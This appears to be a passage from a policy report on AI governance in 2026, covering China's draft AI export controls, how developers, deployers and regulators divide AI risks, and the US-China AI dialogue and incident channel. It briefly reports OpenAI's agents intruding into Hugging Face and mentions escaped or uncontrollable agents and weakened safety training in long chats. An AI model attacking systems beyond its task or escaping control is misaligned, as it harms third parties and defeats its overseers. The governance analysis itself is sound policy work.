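On 16 October, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry followed with a formal proposal, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), to add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Developers would need a licence to export a large model's weights and other core technology if the model took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released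 Chinese model had reached the training threshold, but that four exceeded the size threshold.

A ministry spokesperson said the proposal would prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and help keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). An American official might have given the same reasons in June. ChinaTalk thinks the rules on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. Both explanations could be true, but the ranking condition fits ChinaTalk's better, since a model can be among the ten most used in the world without being dangerous.

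The two governments also restrict different things. The American order stopped people from using models whose weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. China's draft covers transfers of the technology but not model services, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, so a foreigner could generally still send questions to a model running in China. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and promises automatic licences for some open-source exports. Companies have had to register planned exports since 16 October, but the other rules were still in draft on 20 November, when Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described their scope as unsettled.

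A foreign company is therefore safer from a sudden cut-off with an open Chinese model than with an American one, but only if it has already downloaded the weights. Even then, it can't count on getting the next version. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers now have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

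## Who can manage which risks

Most of the bodies that deal with AI risk existed before AI became important, and the response to a danger depends partly on which of them notices it first. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department had no obvious power to make Anthropic tighten the safeguards on two Claude models, so it used its power to cut foreigners off from them.

A middle position between the narrow and broad frames is that society should manage the whole range of AI risks, but no single body should manage all of them. This only works if each risk has someone who can foresee and reduce it.

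| Body | What it can observe | What it can change | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Test results, training records, use of models on their own servers | The model, its safeguards, the release date | Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training after incidents |
| Deployers, the organisations that use AI | Staff, customers and mistakes in one setting | Which tasks AI does, what it can access, who checks it | Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude |
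| Sector regulators | Uses and failures across one industry | Minimum controls, inspections, licences | The OCC issued guidance for US banks |
| Financial authorities | Debts, trades, shared suppliers | Capital requirements, stress tests | The Bank of England warned about AI borrowing and lowered capital requirements on the same day |
| Labour authorities | Employment, pay, vacancies | Training, benefits, dismissal rules | Stanford economists, outside government, produced the payroll study of young workers |
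| Competition authorities | Market shares, contracts, planned mergers | Mergers, unfair terms, how easily customers can switch | The IMF, which has no competition powers, reviewed 14 large AI deals |
| Export-control agencies | Licence applications, declared buyers | Who may receive chips and software | The US Commerce Department restricted two Claude models for 18 days, and later the rental of chips abroad |
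| International bodies and talks | What governments share and researchers publish | Common definitions, alerts, agreements | The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents |

Labour and competition authorities have strong powers over jobs and markets, but other people did much of this year's work measuring AI's effects in those areas. To help young programmers, a labour ministry needs payroll records like those the Stanford economists got from a private company.

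### Companies that build AI and companies that use it

Developers know the most about their own models, and they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An outside auditor could still catch a developer that skipped its own tests, but can't learn from auditing one company how many banks rely on the same model or how many beginners they have stopped hiring.

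Deployers should probably assess the uses they choose and leave systemic risks to others. Suppose a hospital wants AI to summarise patients' notes. It can start from a harm, such as a doctor missing an allergy, and work backwards through the summary, the screen layout and the two minutes the doctor has to read it. It might then decide to show allergies separately, which no change to the model would have achieved. If the hospital also had to estimate the effect of AI on nursing jobs nationwide, it would lack the data and could not act on the answer.

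American federal agencies already work somewhat like this. They assess each use of AI by its purpose, under guidance from the Biden administration that the Trump administration has kept in place. The guidance recommends that staff not test systems they built themselves. Agencies also have to consult the people affected, though they can choose how.

But developers can't leave every misuse to deployers. Carmakers have to plan for common misuse of their cars, even if it is forbidden in the manual. Similarly, a chatbot's developer can expect some users to talk to it for hours, even if this is against the terms of service, and such long conversations can weaken the effect of its safety training.

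Companies also need outsiders to help decide which risks to address and where. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2009 that setting standards for business takes independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity, and that no single private actor has all four. An AI developer has the technical expertise and the capacity, but it isn't independent, because it profits from the product, and it doesn't represent the people the product affects. Nurses, victims of abuse or a trade union may supply what it lacks, but they have little influence if the company consults them after settling the design.

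The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American nonprofit, and online platforms successfully divide the work of detecting child sexual abuse material. The center's experts decide which images qualify and store a digital fingerprint of each one. Platforms then automatically compare uploads with the fingerprints, so their engineers don't have to make the legal judgement and the experts don't have to inspect billions of uploads.

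This kind of help needs funding. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein and colleagues (2024) argue that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, because outsiders need a lot of access and the results could help attackers. They estimate that the EU or the United States could need hundreds of staff for this, while the leaders of the EU code's safety chapter asked for 100.

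The advice to deployers leaves a gap, because firms that assess only their own use will miss the risk that many of them fail at once. They could help close it by reporting a few facts to a regulator instead of doing a larger assessment. Suppose a regulator sends 400 banks a short form asking which model they use to decide on loans, and 260 name the same one. The regulator then knows that one fault could affect 65% of its banks, which no bank could have worked out alone.

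### When one body's policy raises another's risk

Some risks are not clearly anyone's responsibility to manage. For instance, nobody supervises a criminal who has downloaded an open-weight model. Side effects of policy can be harder to notice, because the body that causes them may be doing its own job well.

Suppose four AI developers agree to delay their next models for six months to finish testing. A safety official would welcome the pause, but a competition authority might see a cartel, because rivals have agreed to withhold better products. If the companies' lawyers fear an investigation, the developers may never discuss a delay. The competition authority would then have made a race between developers harder to stop without deciding anything about AI safety.

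The June order on Anthropic's models had a similar side effect on an ally, because Britain's AI Security Institute would have needed an American licence to check the repair.

On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to American chips. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting, and China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side in talks with China on AI, so he would have had to deal with most of any damage to those talks.

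Bessent did not object to chip controls, and was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting certain Nvidia chips, according to an Associated Press report relayed by Head Topics. Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits, and told reporters he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". So the president weighed one policy against the other, but apparently on grounds of courtesy and timing. There is no sign that anyone estimated how the rule would affect the AI talks, or what the talks would be worth.

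A modest remedy is to require each body to list a new policy's effects in both directions, as in the method for assessing export controls, and send the list to any other body whose risks the policy might increase. That body could have ten days to reply or, in an emergency, could reply after the policy takes effect. The Treasury would then have had to say in writing what it expected to lose, though this would not have settled how strict the chip rule should be. Ten days might have been too long to wait in June, but calling the British institute would have taken an hour.

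### What rivals could safely work on together

Governments that distrust each other may still want to reduce the same danger. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too.

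Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for similar opportunities in AI. They consider four ways in which joint safety research could backfire:

- It could make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help a rival to catch up.
- It could reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
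- It could give a rival the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They find that research on verification and on shared protocols carries less of this risk than work on infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification means checking a claim, such as how much compute a developer says it used to train a model. A better way to check that figure probably won't make any model more capable. Governments can also agree beforehand what inspectors may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries could fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn how its owner protects it, and a country that helped design the checking method might build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in the open and rewarding people who find flaws.

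Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. They mostly record what both sides already know, so there is little to steal. Their weakness is political, since governments and companies have used international standards to favour their own industries.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because people can use it for other purposes, such as training a dangerous model on a computing cluster built for safety research. Evaluations are risky partly because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. Telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. A rival that learns a new technique like this can use it immediately. Tests for bias or false statements are much safer to share. Bucknall and colleagues don't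 rule out cooperation on either infrastructure or evaluations.

Their ranking covers the dangers of cooperation and leaves the benefits for later research, so the safest topic could also be the least useful. For example, two governments could agree on how to define an incident but never report any. Verification looks more valuable because an agreement to slow down would be hard to trust without it, but methods for checking compute are still at an early stage.

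### China's wider agenda

China wants to discuss more than technical safety with the US. In May 2026 its foreign ministry said the two countries should promote the "development and governance" of AI together, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After the September summit, a spokesman called the dialogue a path to "AI for good and for all" and asked for the UN to have a central role, Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. Bessent mentioned narrower topics: AI agents that nobody can control, and cyber and biological weapons reaching people outside governments.

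"Development" could mean very different things. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested that the two sides could compare how they handle AI's effect on youth employment. Such a comparison is safer than much technical work by the standards of Bucknall and colleagues, because employment policies reveal little about how to build a weapon or a better model. But if development means access to advanced chips, it could directly help a rival catch up, which the American controls are meant to prevent.

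Sun thinks it may help to leave chip exports to separate meetings. A quarrel over chips would then be less likely to stop one government from warning the other about an escaped agent. But China probably values chips more than anything else the United States can offer. Belfield proposes exchanging them for inspections, which negotiators can't do if they can't discuss chips. Starting with incidents seems sensible, since both sides gain from a warning even if they never agree on anything else.

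China and the United States haven't separated AI very far from trade. They held their first AI dialogue under their existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This gives the AI talks senior negotiators and regular meetings, but a trade dispute could also interrupt them. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

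### The US–China dialogue so far

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an AI dialogue. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first round in New York on 20 September. Later that week Xi visited the White House, and the governments announced another round for November and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The risk depends on what they share. Explaining when a developer should test a model is close to sharing a protocol, while handing over the questions used to test whether a model helps with weapons would expose much more.

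The incident channel fits the safer part of the agenda, but its rules are vague. The American proposal covered AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

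The intrusion into Hugging Face shows why those details matter. OpenAI's agents attacked another US-based company, so officials might have decided that the incident did not threaten national security or concern China. They also could not have told China whose agents were responsible until OpenAI came forward. A government can only pass on what its companies have noticed and reported, so governments can warn each other quickly only if companies are required to report incidents quickly to their own government.

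The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans "should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). That would go well beyond Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement, which concerned nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader deal on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety.

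The Chinese account mentions neither. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the article presents this as his own view. Until both governments publish the same commitment, there is little to hold either to. They had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper.

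### If nobody is responsible for the total

A serious drawback of dividing the work is that nobody may be limiting the total risk. Suppose five regulators each accept a 1% chance per year of a major AI disaster in their own area, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 5% a year and almost 40% over a decade. Each regulator has kept to a limit that sounds strict, but nobody chose the 40% risk, and perhaps nobody would have accepted it. Real risks are harder to add up because few have reliable probabilities and one disaster can cause another.

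A government can start by mapping, for each major harm, the people, organisations and technology that contribute to it, and which body could act at each point. It could then see gaps before an accident. For example, if nobody is responsible for collecting data on which models banks share, a minister could assign that job.

Someone also has to keep track of who can manage which risks as this changes. The European Systemic Risk Board does similar work in finance. It brings together central banks and supervisors, and can issue warnings and recommendations. A body that rejects a recommendation has to explain why. A similar board for AI could include labour, competition, security and export-control officials, who would keep their own powers. It would need regular reports from developers and deployers to identify risks.

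Such a board could be ignored, as advisers often are. But a board with the power to overrule everyone else would be close to the single body that the middle position rejects, and it would cover more subjects than its staff could master. A reasonable compromise is for the board to identify conflicts and elected leaders to settle them by a deadline, publishing their reasons where secrecy allows. Accepting more diplomatic risk for tighter chip controls is a political choice, so a cabinet is better placed to make it than a technical institute.

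The United States has begun to appoint a coordinator. In September, Trump announced plans for a new AI adviser and an AI force modelled on the Space Force, according to LB.ua. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reports that in October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. An intelligence chief is well placed to compare foreign threats with dangerous models, but he would need a lot of help to give the same attention to junior hiring or bank loans.

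At the international level, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closest to assessing the full range of AI risks. Bucknall and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by a UN advisory body for a yearly scientific survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. Its 40 experts summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report, which must be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. The panel can therefore cover jobs and inequality as well as dangerous models, but its remit excludes military AI, so it can't fully assess the danger of an AI race between states.

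The panel also can't make anyone act. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, while Trump opposed global AI regulation at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If the panel warned that too many of the world's banks depended on the same model, each country's financial regulator would still decide whether to ask its banks which model they use.
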